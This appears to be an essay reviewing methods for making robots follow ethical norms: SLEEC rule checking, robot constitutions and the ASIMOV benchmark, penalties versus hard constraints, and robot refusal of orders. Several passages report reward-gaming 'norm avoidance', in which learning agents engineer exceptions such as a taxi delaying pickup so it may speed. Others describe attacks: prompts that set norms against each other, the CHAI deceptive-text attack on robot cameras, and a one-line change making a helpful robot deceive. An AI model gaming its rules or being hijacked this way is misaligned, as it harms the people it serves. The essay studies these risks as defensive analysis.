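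BS 8611, the British guide to ethical robot design, lists hazards that a robot might pose. The designer decides which ones apply, estimates how likely and serious the harm would be, chooses a way to reduce it and checks that the remedy works. The first edition discussed privacy, deception, whether a robot should form an emotional bond with its user, and whether robots might behave in racist or sexist ways, according to Digital Trends' *Forget Asimov's Three Laws, the U.K. issues official ethics guidance on robots*. In 2020 Alan Winfield and colleagues tried this kind of ethical risk assessment on RoboTED, a hypothetical robot teddy bear, and it prompted changes to the design.

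A list helps most with hazards that someone has already encountered. BSI took seven years to publish the second edition of its guide, and a firm could have designed and sold several generations of robots in that time. Firms can also treat a list as a form to fill in once. Eide and Holt, citing research in Norwegian care settings, favour repeated workshops that record disagreements.

A team could follow both documents carefully and still write requirements that contradict each other. Someone reading the requirements may spot an obvious conflict, such as the one between an off-switch and a duty to detect every fall, but will probably miss one that depends on timing.

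### Rules that a computer can check

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage method for turning norms into rules precise enough for software to check. These are called SLEEC rules, after the five adjectives in the title. The paper's example is ALMI, a prototype care robot with wheels and an arm. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and calls for help after a fall or a fire.

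1. The team lists what the robot can detect and do. A camera brings privacy norms into play, and a duty of care may mean that the robot needs a way to call for help.
2. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users choose the principles that matter and find something observable to stand for each. Asking for a person's assent, for example, stands for respecting their autonomy. They then write rules of the form "when this happens, do that within so many minutes", with "unless" clauses for exceptions.
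3. Software checks the rules for contradictions and other faults.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot's training data and into guardrails, meaning software that blocks or requires actions while the robot runs.
5. Software checks whether a model of the finished design obeys the rules.

If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one or cancels the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancellation a good result if the alternative is a robot that breaks norms.

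Two of the published rules for ALMI say, in plain English:

- **Smoke rule.** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- **Fall rule.** When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

Each of them looks reasonable. To check them together, a toolkit called SLEEC-TK translates them into a formal language of events and clock ticks. A model checker, which is a program that searches through possible sequences of events, then looks for a sequence in which the robot cannot obey both. Suppose a woman falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds $s$ minutes later. The smoke rule requires a call between $s$ and $s + 2$, but the fall rule forbids any call before minute 4. The robot has no permitted moment to call if

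$$s + 2 < 4$$

so an alarm in the first two minutes after the fall makes the rules contradict each other. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The two minutes that the smoke rule allows will then always outlast it. (Their explanation gives the original ban as three minutes, though their table has four. The conflict exists either way.)

The toolkit also finds redundant rules, meaning rules that a robot always obeys if it obeys another rule. If a lawyer added a rule requiring a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm, any robot that obeyed the existing smoke rule would already comply. The team could delete the new rule or ask the lawyer what it was for.

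Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into logic. The team also gives it a list of things the robot must still be able to do and a list of outcomes it must prevent. In ALMI's rules, it found a more alarming fault than the clash over smoke. The fall rule forbids the robot to call for help if the person does not assent, and an unconscious person cannot assent. The wording was presumably meant for a conscious person who refuses help. The repaired rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent, so the robot needs a new ability to check for responsiveness, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

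*Analyzing and debugging normative requirements via satisfiability checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) has the best numbers on how often such faults turn up. In nine case studies, teams that included ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers used the logic-based method on 233 rules for care robots, drones and other systems. They found 62 faults, about one for every four rules. This is good evidence that experts write faulty rules and that software can find the faults. The studies tested the rules, not robots in people's homes, so they don't show that the resulting robots treated anyone better.

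The check on the finished design can reveal a conflict between a task and a norm. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, engineers have let the robot ALMI finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The software produces a sequence in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and calls for help after five minutes, although the rule allows only four. The engineers can tell from this sequence which design choice to change.

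Such a proof covers a model of the robot, which may differ from the robot itself. If the fall detector mistakes a man on the floor for a rug, the rule is never triggered. A rule can also change when it is turned into software. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for the repaired fall rule as blocking the call unless the person assents or a more urgent event, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. A programmer who followed that description literally would again leave an unconscious person without help.

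*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into logic that widely available solvers can process, adds that the whole system still needs an ethical review. One reason is that the rules do not set the system's overall objectives. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that they govern only how it responds to particular conditions. For example, a surveillance robot could obey a flawless set of SLEEC rules while doing a job it should not have been given.

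Many newer robots learn their movements from examples, so engineers have no readable design to check. They can instead run the robot in simulation and check each run against formal safety rules. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from one such test, SafeVLA-Bench. Control programs that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of runs. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. For example, a robot might put the coffee pot on the burner as instructed but hit something on the way. A firm that measured only task completion would miss the collision and release the robot.

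### Written constitutions

When a language model plans a robot's actions, its designers can put rules into the model's instructions in ordinary English, in a document engineers call a constitution. An early example was Google DeepMind's AutoRT, announced in January 2024, which sent robots around office buildings to collect training data. One model described what a robot's camera showed, and another proposed tasks and then checked them against the constitution. The constitution began with a version of Asimov's laws. It also prohibited tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, and stated that the robot had only one arm. AutoRT ran up to 20 robots at once and collected 77,000 trials over seven months. As further safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints grew too large, and a human supervisor with an off-switch kept them in sight.

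Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, thought a handwritten constitution would miss too many rare situations. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), they generated rules from data instead. They took ordinary pictures from robots' cameras, had a model suggest dangerous changes, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and used an image generator to make them. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids the robot from pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

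The researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV to compare constitutions. Its questions come from the altered pictures, injury reports from American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. Each question gives a situation and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on. The model decides whether the instruction violates its constitution or, if it has none, whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements.

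Sermanet and colleagues also ran an "adversary" version, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution strictly. They wanted to see how much guidance comes from the written rules and how much from the model's own judgement. They compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
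|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine rules by Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best generated constitution scored 84.3%, against 58.6% for no constitution. Most of that gap comes from the adversary version. Under normal conditions, the best constitution scored 4.1 percentage points higher than no constitution and 2.6 points higher than Asimov's laws. The benchmark has 1,140 human labels, which implies a standard error of about one point, and picking the best of 339 constitutions inflates the winner's score. So there is only weak evidence that generated rules help a well-behaved model more than Asimov's laws do. There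 is much stronger evidence that detailed rules help when the model's own judgement is bad, although the adversary version tells the model to keep obeying its constitution, which a real attacker would be unlikely to do.

The winning constitution is also about as long as a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want humans to review every constitution carefully before a robot uses it, and few people would review one that long closely. The version with 32 rules has an average score two points lower but is a twenty-fourth as long, so it seems the better choice for most purposes.

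Models are also better at judging an instruction correctly than at acting within limits. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested the leading models of September 2025 on a second version of the benchmark. The best three identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Another part of the test gave models a particular robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and had them point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle. The answers broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Eide and Holt treat this as evidence that models would also mishandle a care-home resident's request for insulin, which a robot should pass to a nurse. That inference seems weak, because estimating the weight of a box is a different skill from knowing who may give out medicine.

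Newer models do better. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google DeepMind's April 2026 robotics models beat Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, at recognising injury risks, by 6% in text and 10% in video. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that ER 2, which followed in July, beat ER 1.6 and other leading models at keeping to physical limits and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work only once the area was clear. These results concern physical danger, so they don't show whether a robot would protect a patient's privacy, for example by not filming her getting dressed.

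### Situations that nobody listed

ALMI's repaired fall rule still has a gap. Suppose a man falls, hits his head and tells the robot to leave him alone, then loses consciousness two minutes later. He was responsive and did not assent when he fell, so the "unless" clause replaced the robot's duty to call for help with a one-minute ban on calling. The ban is now over and the robot may call, but the rule doesn't require it to unless the software reports the fall again. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient.

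A defender of written rules would say that this gap is easy to close, which is a good reply for a robot with a few dozen rules and a narrow job. The team can add a rule requiring a call whenever a fallen person stops responding, rerun the checks and update the guardrail without fully retraining the robot. The tools may also help find such gaps. If the team had listed "an unconscious person gets no help" as an outcome to prevent, LEGOS-SLEEC could have searched for ways it might happen. This would help because people can probably list terrible outcomes more completely than the ways they could happen.

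The case for amending rules is less convincing for constitutions written in ordinary English. Sermanet and colleagues automated the amendments. A language model generates a case where a rule fails, rewrites the rule to cover it and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended version refers to minimising harm. Five rounds of this raised one generated constitution's average score from 68.7% to 80.6%. But the score for Asimov's laws fell from 75.1% to 69.7% after one round and 67.7% after ten. A likely reason is that "minimise harm" leaves more to the model's judgement than "do not injure", and the adversary version of the test corrupts that judgement. The laws also lost between two and four points under normal conditions.

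A constitution also can't be rechecked as rigorously as a set of SLEEC rules. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting conflicts between its rules to future work. Their model also applied some rules too literally, and flagged cutting a banana as a problem because the banana was fragile. They conclude that a constitution needs to be combined with common sense, so the outcome depends on the model when two rules conflict or no rule fits.

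Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that language models are bad at resolving conflicts between norms. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many successful attacks set one of these norms against another. Millière argues that people resist such manipulation better because they can stop and think about which norm matters more in the situation. Training gives a model only shallow habits of responding safely to certain kinds of request, so an attacker can get past them by framing the conflict in an unfamiliar way. Millière adds that models trained to reason step by step still have this problem.

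The argument concerns chatbots, but it would apply to a robot that uses a language model to interpret its rules. A visitor could tell the care robot that the patient will come to harm unless it unlocks the medicine cabinet. The visitor might not have to speak, since *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an attack called CHAI that hijacks robots by placing deceptive text in view of their cameras.

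Some of the robotics evidence is more encouraging. Jindal and colleagues found that every model they tested kept to physical limits better when it had more time to reason. Sermanet and colleagues showed that a separate model can catch bad commands from a planner that an attacker has compromised. In seven driving situations, such as an order to hit a pedestrian, a checker with a constitution of 24 generated rules caught every bad command. A checker with no constitution did too, when its instructions told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. Seven situations are very few, and whether to run over a pedestrian is not a hard moral question. The tests show that reasoning and a separate checker help with clear violations, but they barely test Millière's claim about genuine conflicts.

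Designers can also have the robot ask a person for help when it is uncertain. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that partly measures whether a model does this. Asking for help would cover many situations that nobody listed in advance, provided that the robot detects its uncertainty and someone answers in time. A manipulated model may not be uncertain, and so may not ask for help.

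Google DeepMind combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards, which its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The comparison holds only if the safeguards have different weaknesses. If a constitution and a checking model depend on similar language models, the same attacker may well defeat both. A locked medicine cabinet will stay shut whatever the visitor says, because the robot does not have the key.

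## How a running robot chooses between its task and a norm

A lock can keep a robot out of a medicine cabinet, but most norms have no physical barrier to enforce them. When a care robot detects a fall, for example, nothing physically stops it from sending a nurse live video of the patient on the floor. Whether it does depends on how its designer programmed it to handle conflicts between privacy and its task.

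### Penalties and limits

Let $T(a)$ be the value of an action $a$ for the robot's task, and $V(a)$ the number of norm violations it involves. If the designer treats privacy as a weighted norm, the robot takes the action with the highest score after a penalty $\lambda$ for each violation:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\,T(a) - \lambda V(a)\,\right]$$

If the designer treats privacy as a hard constraint, the robot considers only actions that violate nothing, and takes the most valuable of those:

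$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,:\, V(a) = 0} T(a)$$

Suppose sending video is worth 10 because the nurse can see what happened, but it breaches privacy once. An anonymous alert is worth 7 and does not breach privacy. Under the weighted norm, video scores $10 - \lambda$ and the alert scores 7, so the robot sends video whenever the penalty $\lambda$ is below 3.

Suppose the patient is bleeding, and the values rise to 50 for video and 20 for the alert. The robot now sends video if the penalty is below 30. With a penalty of 5, it sends the alert after an ordinary fall, when the alert is worth 7 and video is worth 5 after the penalty. In the emergency it sends video, which is worth 45 after the penalty, compared with 20 for the alert. Under the hard constraint, the robot sends the alert both times, so the nurse arrives at the emergency without knowing that the patient is bleeding.

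Most people would probably prefer the robot with the penalty of 5. But it behaves well only because 5 lies between 3 and 30, and the designer may have little idea where those thresholds are. *Position* (2025), a paper on training neural networks, argues that a penalty has no meaning on its own, because it only sets an exchange rate between quantities in different units. If an engineer rescales the task values so that video is worth 100 and the alert 70, a penalty of 5 is too small to protect privacy. With several norms, the designer has to choose all the penalties together. A limit such as "no more than one identifiable picture a day", by contrast, is in units that a patient can understand and argue about.

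Penalties can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose clear video is worth 10 but shows both the patient and a visitor, which counts as two breaches. Blurring the visitor leaves one breach and lowers the value to 8. The alert is still worth 7. Blurred video beats the alert only if $\lambda < 1$, and it beats clear video only if $\lambda > 2$, so no penalty makes the robot choose it. A limit of one breach does, because it excludes clear video. *Position* makes the general point that a limit can reach every efficient trade-off, including some that a weighted sum misses.

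A third problem arises when the task value has no ceiling. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), studies software that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If the reward can grow without bound, it can always become large enough to outweigh the penalty for a violation. Setting the reward to zero after a violation doesn't work either. An action that would have earned a negative reward then earns zero if it breaks a rule, and a second violation brings no further penalty.

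Hard constraints avoid all of these problems but fail in other ways, most obviously with the bleeding patient. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined therapy chatbot with a similar problem. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The chatbot has a rule to protect sensitive data, including the patient's location, so it tells no one. A human overseer has to notice the inaction and add a rule that reporting a foreseeable risk of harm takes priority over privacy.

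The second formula can also return nothing. If every option, including standing still, breaches some norm, then no action has $V(a) = 0$ and the robot has no instruction to follow. Uncertainty makes this more common, since nearly everything a robot does carries a small chance of a violation.

Alcaraz uses a method that always returns an action. The software keeps only the actions with the fewest expected norm violations, then takes the one with the highest reward. In one example, an autonomous taxi approaches a customer on a city road with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. The taxi may not stop on the road, but there is a parking space nearby.

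| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 and parks. With a penalty instead, it would stop on the road unless the penalty exceeded 40. In a simulated town, a taxi trained this way earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation.

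This method will give up any amount of reward to avoid a tiny extra risk, so Alcaraz offers a version with a tolerance. Suppose the first of three actions earns 10 with no expected violations, the second earns 15 with 0.2, and the third earns 20 with 1. The original method picks the first. With a tolerance of 0.3, the software treats the first two as equally compliant and picks the second. But the software ignores the norm when choosing between actions within the tolerance, so it would pick the second even if that action earned only 10.01.

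### A thousand simulated rescues

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) measured how much following a norm hinders a robot's task. It simulated a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five randomly placed 4-by-4 hazard zones, and a safe haven in one corner. A user assigns the vehicle one victim. The vehicle can carry two people and must reach each victim within 45 time units. Entering a hazardous cell violates a norm.

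Five designs of agent drove the vehicle through the same 1,000 random scenarios. All had the same planning software and differed only in when they would change the plan on the way. Three of them could pick up another victim within five cells if doing so raised this score:

$$U = 100 \cdot \text{rescued} + 50 \cdot \text{carrying} - 100 \cdot \text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}$$

In this score, avoiding hazards is a norm with a very small weight. Picking someone up adds 50 points, and each unit of hazard exposure subtracts one point.

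The table gives each agent's rules and how often it rescued the assigned victim when hazards did not slow the vehicle. In the paper, the obedient agent is called "amoral", the norm-keeping agent "deontic" and the combined agent "utilitarian-deontic".

| Agent | When it will pick up another victim | Avoids hazards | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Never | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | If the score rises | No | 63.3% |
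| Norm-keeping | Never | Yes | 81.1% |
| Combined | If the score rises and the norm allows it | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | As the combined agent, but only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and at most once per mission | Yes | 81.1% |

Before each move, the norm-keeping agent checks whether another available move would lead to a state that ranks higher under the norm. If so, it replaces the planned move with that one and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

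Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate the designs with an example in which a user sends the vehicle to rescue John. The obedient agent drives straight to him through the hazards. The utilitarian agent detects Sheila on the way and diverts to her, missing John's deadline. The combined agent also diverts to Sheila, but by a safe route, and it too misses John's deadline. The dutiful agent calculates that John would die if it stopped for Sheila, so it fetches John first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

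In the first version of the experiment, entering a hazardous cell took six units of time instead of one. The obedient agent rescued 72.6% of assigned victims and the norm-keeping agent 81.3%, a gap far too big to be chance across 1,000 scenarios. The obedient agent did worse because it ignored the delay. A driver who cared only about speed would also have avoided the hazardous cells. Following the norm and doing the task mostly meant taking the same route, so the result shows little about what happens when they conflict.

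The second version removed the delay but kept the norm. The obedient agent now rescued every assigned victim, while the norm-keeping agent still rescued about 81%. Keeping the norm in this setting meant rescuing about 19 fewer of every hundred assigned victims.

Part of that price could come from the norm-keeping agent's crude driving, since it swaps single steps without planning a new route. A rough calculation suggests another explanation. Each hazard zone covers 16 of the 400 cells, or 4%. Five zones that may overlap cover on average

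$$1 - 0.96^5 \approx 18.5\%$$

of the grid. If victims are equally likely to be anywhere, about 18.5% of the assigned ones are inside a hazard zone, where the norm-keeping agent won't go. It failed to rescue 18.9%. So the price probably falls almost entirely on the people in the fire or the flood, and a better route planner would save few of them. They are also the people for whom someone would most want a rescue robot.

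The experiment doesn't show whether following the norm is worth the lost rescues. Without the delay, hazards in the simulation harm nobody, so avoiding them has no benefit to offset those losses. A real vehicle might fall through a floor with two people aboard, and if that happened often enough, following the norm would save more people than it left unrescued.

The utilitarian agent's poor result is weaker evidence against weighted norms than it seems, because the agent only compares the score now with the score just after it picks up the extra victim. If the detour causes the assigned victim to die ten steps later, the agent doesn't count that death, though a utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would. The combined agent is equally short-sighted and did even worse on assigned rescues, although it never broke the norm.

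The dutiful agent checks whether it can still keep its commitment, which raised assigned rescues by about 30 points over the combined agent. That gain is larger than the 19 points lost under the norm. The dutiful agent also saved more people overall, averaging 1.54 per mission against the combined agent's 1.36. At least in this setting, a robot that accepts worthwhile detours needs to check how they affect its original task, and neither a penalty nor a hard constraint on hazards makes it do so.

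### Robots that learn to create exceptions

Designers can add exceptions to a hard constraint. The care robot might be allowed to send video only in an emergency, and the rescue vehicle to enter a fire only if someone is inside. But software that learns from rewards may find that it can create those conditions itself.

Alcaraz's simulated taxi was forbidden to speed unless it had a passenger and was running late, and the simulation counted any evening trip with a passenger as late. In one version of the town, the taxi lost no reward for time spent before the pick-up. It learned to wait until evening to fetch its passenger so that it would be allowed to speed. It earned the best possible reward, 140.5, and the simulation recorded no violations.

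Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so they could go out for walks. Another example is a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when next to an orange one. Eating ghosts still earns points, so a learning agent has a reason to move next to orange ghosts.

A care robot could even let a patient fall in order to earn more points. Suppose it earns 50 points for sending video in an emergency and 7 for an ordinary alert, and it detects that a patient is dizzy. A warning might prevent the fall, and the robot would then lose the chance to earn 50. The weighted norm creates the same incentive without any explicit exception, since a penalty of 5 still leaves 45 points for the emergency. The designer can remove the incentive by also deducting points for the fall, but only if they anticipate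 the problem.

Alcaraz's remedy is to have the software keep track of who caused the exception. The agent counts as responsible if it took an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. The software then ranks its options by three things in order:

1. the fewest outright violations;
2. the least use of exceptions that the agent itself is responsible for;
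3. the highest reward.

One test case is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. A tram that only maximizes reward waits at a stop to collect more passengers, falls behind, and then speeds. Under the new ranking, the tram leaves on time.

The basic ranking doesn't handle every case. A car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the road, and because the car didn't put the obstacle there, the ranking allows this even when a longer legal route exists. A second version fixes this by preferring the most compliant route to the goal. A third version also lets the agent use an exception that it caused while pursuing another legitimate goal, such as sharing electricity with neighbours. Out of six test cases, the three versions got four, five and six right, while an agent that only maximised reward got one right.

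These cases are tiny and contain no chance events, and Alcaraz built them from the same factors as the definition of norm avoidance. The perfect score therefore shows that the third version does what the definition requires, but not that it would work in a hospital. The third version also depends on the designer's list of legitimate goals. If a tram waits for a passenger in a wheelchair and then has to hurry, the software can distinguish this from cheating only if helping that passenger is on the list. Alcaraz also points out that two agents could each create the exception the other needs, which none of the methods covers.

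### Norms that change while the robot runs

A robot may have to follow a norm that didn't exist when it was built, because patients change their minds. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus built software that learns such norms from conversation (*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, 2026). In their example, a woman called Karli says that nobody may share her medical records. After she marries, she lets her husband know her prescriptions. Later, she wants her children to know about her health conditions.

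Before the software carries out a plan that would reveal something about Karli, it must be able to prove from what she has said that she allows the disclosure. If it can't, it assumes that she doesn't. The designer can reverse this default for harmless acts such as walking or sitting, so that the software may do them unless someone has forbidden them.

Under the cautious default, four rules settle conflicts between Karli's statements:

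- A later, narrower permission makes an exception to an earlier ban. Her husband may now hear about her prescriptions, but not the rest of her records.
- A later ban that covers everything in an earlier permission cancels it.
- A narrower ban limits a broader permission, whichever came first.
- If a ban and a permission merely overlap, the ban wins where they do. If Karli allows people to see her records but says "Do not upset my husband", the software may share the records only when that won't upset him.

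The result is a hard constraint whose content the patient can edit. This suits the care robot well, because a patient could forbid all video and later allow it for one nurse without anyone retraining the robot. But if she were bleeding and had not already made an exception for emergencies, the robot would still send only an alert, however valuable the video would be.

Olson and colleagues proved that their rules never classify the same act as both allowed and forbidden. They also tested a chatbot, SocialBot, on 1,536 artificial conversations about people's tastes in food, drink and academic subjects, and it answered every question correctly. This is good evidence that SocialBot follows its rules, but the conversations covered only one kind of act, and the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves.

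Two limitations matter more for a robot. The software treats "you must tell my children" only as permission, so it will answer the children if they ask but won't go and find them. It also follows one person's norms at a time. If a patient forbids video and the daughter who bought the robot demands it, the rules provide no way to decide whose wishes count.

The robot could hand such a decision to a person. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) recommends planning for this in self-driving vehicles. Designers would use simulations to find likely conflicts between values and discuss them with the people affected, such as cyclists whom a car passes legally but uncomfortably close. They would then specify when the vehicle may follow a fixed ranking of values and when it must give up control.

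This seems sensible for conflicts that develop slowly. It helps much less when a patient is bleeding at night and no nurse is at the desk, so the designer still needs to decide what the robot does if nobody answers.

Rakow and colleagues also suggest a kind of norm that fits neither formula. For example, a car might have to put the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance it travels. Such a quota allows some breaches without assigning a penalty to each one. But they leave open how often a machine may disregard a value and still count as upholding it.

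### Whether an optimiser can be governed by norms

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that a machine that works purely by optimising can't be governed by norms, however well its designer sets the penalties. Sarma's main target is language models trained on human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high scores.

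Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. A rule forbids something specific, such as a particular output. A norm, such as not asserting things without evidence, applies even in situations that nobody listed. According to Sarma, a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as fixed, no matter what it could gain by crossing them, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one.

Sarma argues that an optimiser can neither treat a value as non-negotiable nor really stop. Training combines all values into one score, so the system can trade any value for another. If accuracy adds 100 points, the system will sacrifice it as soon as doing so brings 101 points of user satisfaction. The system never really stops because it always produces the highest-scoring option. Even a refusal is an output chosen for its score, and a clever prompt can change the scores. Sarma concludes that more training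 or larger models can't fix this.

The part about prices correctly describes weighted norms, as in the example of the care robot, which sends video whenever the penalty is below 3. Sarma argues that it also applies to the other designs.

One of those arguments is about ranked goals, such as Alcaraz's method of minimising violations first and maximising reward second. Sarma argues that a ranking contains a hidden exchange rate, which appears at the point where the system stops improving the first goal and turns to the second. This is true of Alcaraz's version with a tolerance, where that point is 0.3 expected violations, but not of the strict version, where no amount of reward makes up for any increase in expected violations.

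Some designs put the ethical check outside the optimiser. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for military robots is an early example, and Jahn and colleagues' GRACE is a recent one. In GRACE, a moral module applies explicit rules, with priorities between them, to list the permissible kinds of action. A decision-making module, which can be almost any AI system, picks the most useful action of those kinds. A guard then blocks the chosen action if it isn't one of the permitted kinds. In the therapy example, if the chatbot tries to report a risk of self-harm by dialling a number that isn't an emergency number, the guard can reject the call.

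The guard seems to meet Sarma's requirements, since a boundary triggers it, not a low score, and it stops the action directly. But Sarma says that GRACE confirms the argument, because designers need a separate check only if the optimiser can't govern itself. In Sarma's view, managing an instrument from outside doesn't turn it into an agent.

That reply shifts the question from what the machine does to what kind of machine it is, but a patient who wants no video sent has no reason to care whether the part that blocks it is inside the optimiser or next to it. The proof covers only systems in which maximising an objective determines every step, which excludes a robot with a working guard. Sarma accepts that machines with some non-optimising part raise a separate question whose answer depends on the particular design. So the argument doesn't rule out building a robot that reliably keeps a norm.

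Sarma's standard would also be hard to use. Sarma says outside observation can show that a system lacks the capacity for norms, but can never conclusively show that one has it. An engineer could therefore never certify that a robot meets the standard, however well it behaved.

Still, the GRACE examples support a weaker version of Sarma's argument. The chatbot that kept the patient's location secret followed its rules exactly, and a human had to see that keeping the secret was wrong. Jahn and colleagues then make the case harder by having the patient also ask the chatbot not to intervene. Its rules now support both reporting the danger and respecting the patient's wish, with no priority between them. The moral module lists both as permissible, and the decision-making module picks one, partly based on its own objective. So the optimiser makes the choice in the most difficult conflict. A designer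 can add another priority, but only after noticing that it is missing, and SLEEC rules and written constitutions have the same weakness.

The guard also has a practical problem, because it must determine whether a particular action counts as, say, protecting someone's privacy. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings this check can only be probabilistic. They have small prototypes and are developing a full version, but have not yet measured how much the checks reduce performance.

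### A helpful robot with one line changed

Keeping a check separate makes it easy to inspect, but also easy to replace. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily it can be replaced, using two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. One stood in for a human and the other was its assistant. They played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two spots on the floor served as the cups, and only the assistant knew which was correct.

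About once a second, the assistant worked out from the "human's" direction of movement which spot it was heading for. It then considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either spot, or pointing at either spot. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up, on the assumption that the human would go wherever the assistant pointed. It scored each predicted outcome separately for the human and for itself with the formula

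$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

where $d$ is the final distance in metres from the wrong spot. A player that ends up on the wrong spot scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away scores almost 1. If the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2, the software made the assistant take the best one.

One line of code then turned the two scores into a total. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of it, where $q_h$ is the human's score and $q_e$ the assistant's:

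| Total score | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| $q_h$ | Waved and pointed to the correct spot when the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing |
| $q_e$ | Went to the correct spot itself, whatever the human was doing |
| $-q_h$ | Pointed to the wrong spot when the human was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing |

The first assistant is helpful, the second is competitive, and the third is aggressive, making the human lose without gaining anything itself. All three need the same abilities, because an assistant that can predict which gesture will prevent a mistake can also predict which will cause one. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this will hold for ethical robots in general. The better a robot understands people's weaknesses and wishes, the more useful it is to someone who wants to exploit them.

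In this simple demonstration, a robot that always believed the assistant played the human, and Vanderelst and Winfield show only a few runs of each version. The assistant had only a score and no norm against deception. A hard constraint against pointing to the wrong spot would have stopped the aggressive version even after the change to the score. But whoever changed the score could probably have deleted the constraint too, so it would protect better against mistakes than against deliberate misuse.

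Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed. They thought this was unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires law and regulation, with humans always responsible for how robots behave. The server would be most useful against a customer who altered the robot after buying it, but would do little against a dishonest manufacturer, because the manufacturer might well be running the server.

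## Refusing an order, and who answers for overriding the refusal

A person who wants a robot to break a norm can often order it to, without altering its software. For example, a visitor might tell the care robot to film the patient in the next bed, and insist if it refuses. An *override* is a human instruction that makes a robot carry out an order it has refused. It matters for responsibility because the person went ahead even though the refusal had warned them.

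### Five tests for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five tests that an order should pass before a robot accepts it:

1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do the task?
2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to do it?
3. **Priority and timing.** Can it do it right now?
4. **Social role.** Does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. **Permissibility.** Would doing it violate a norm?

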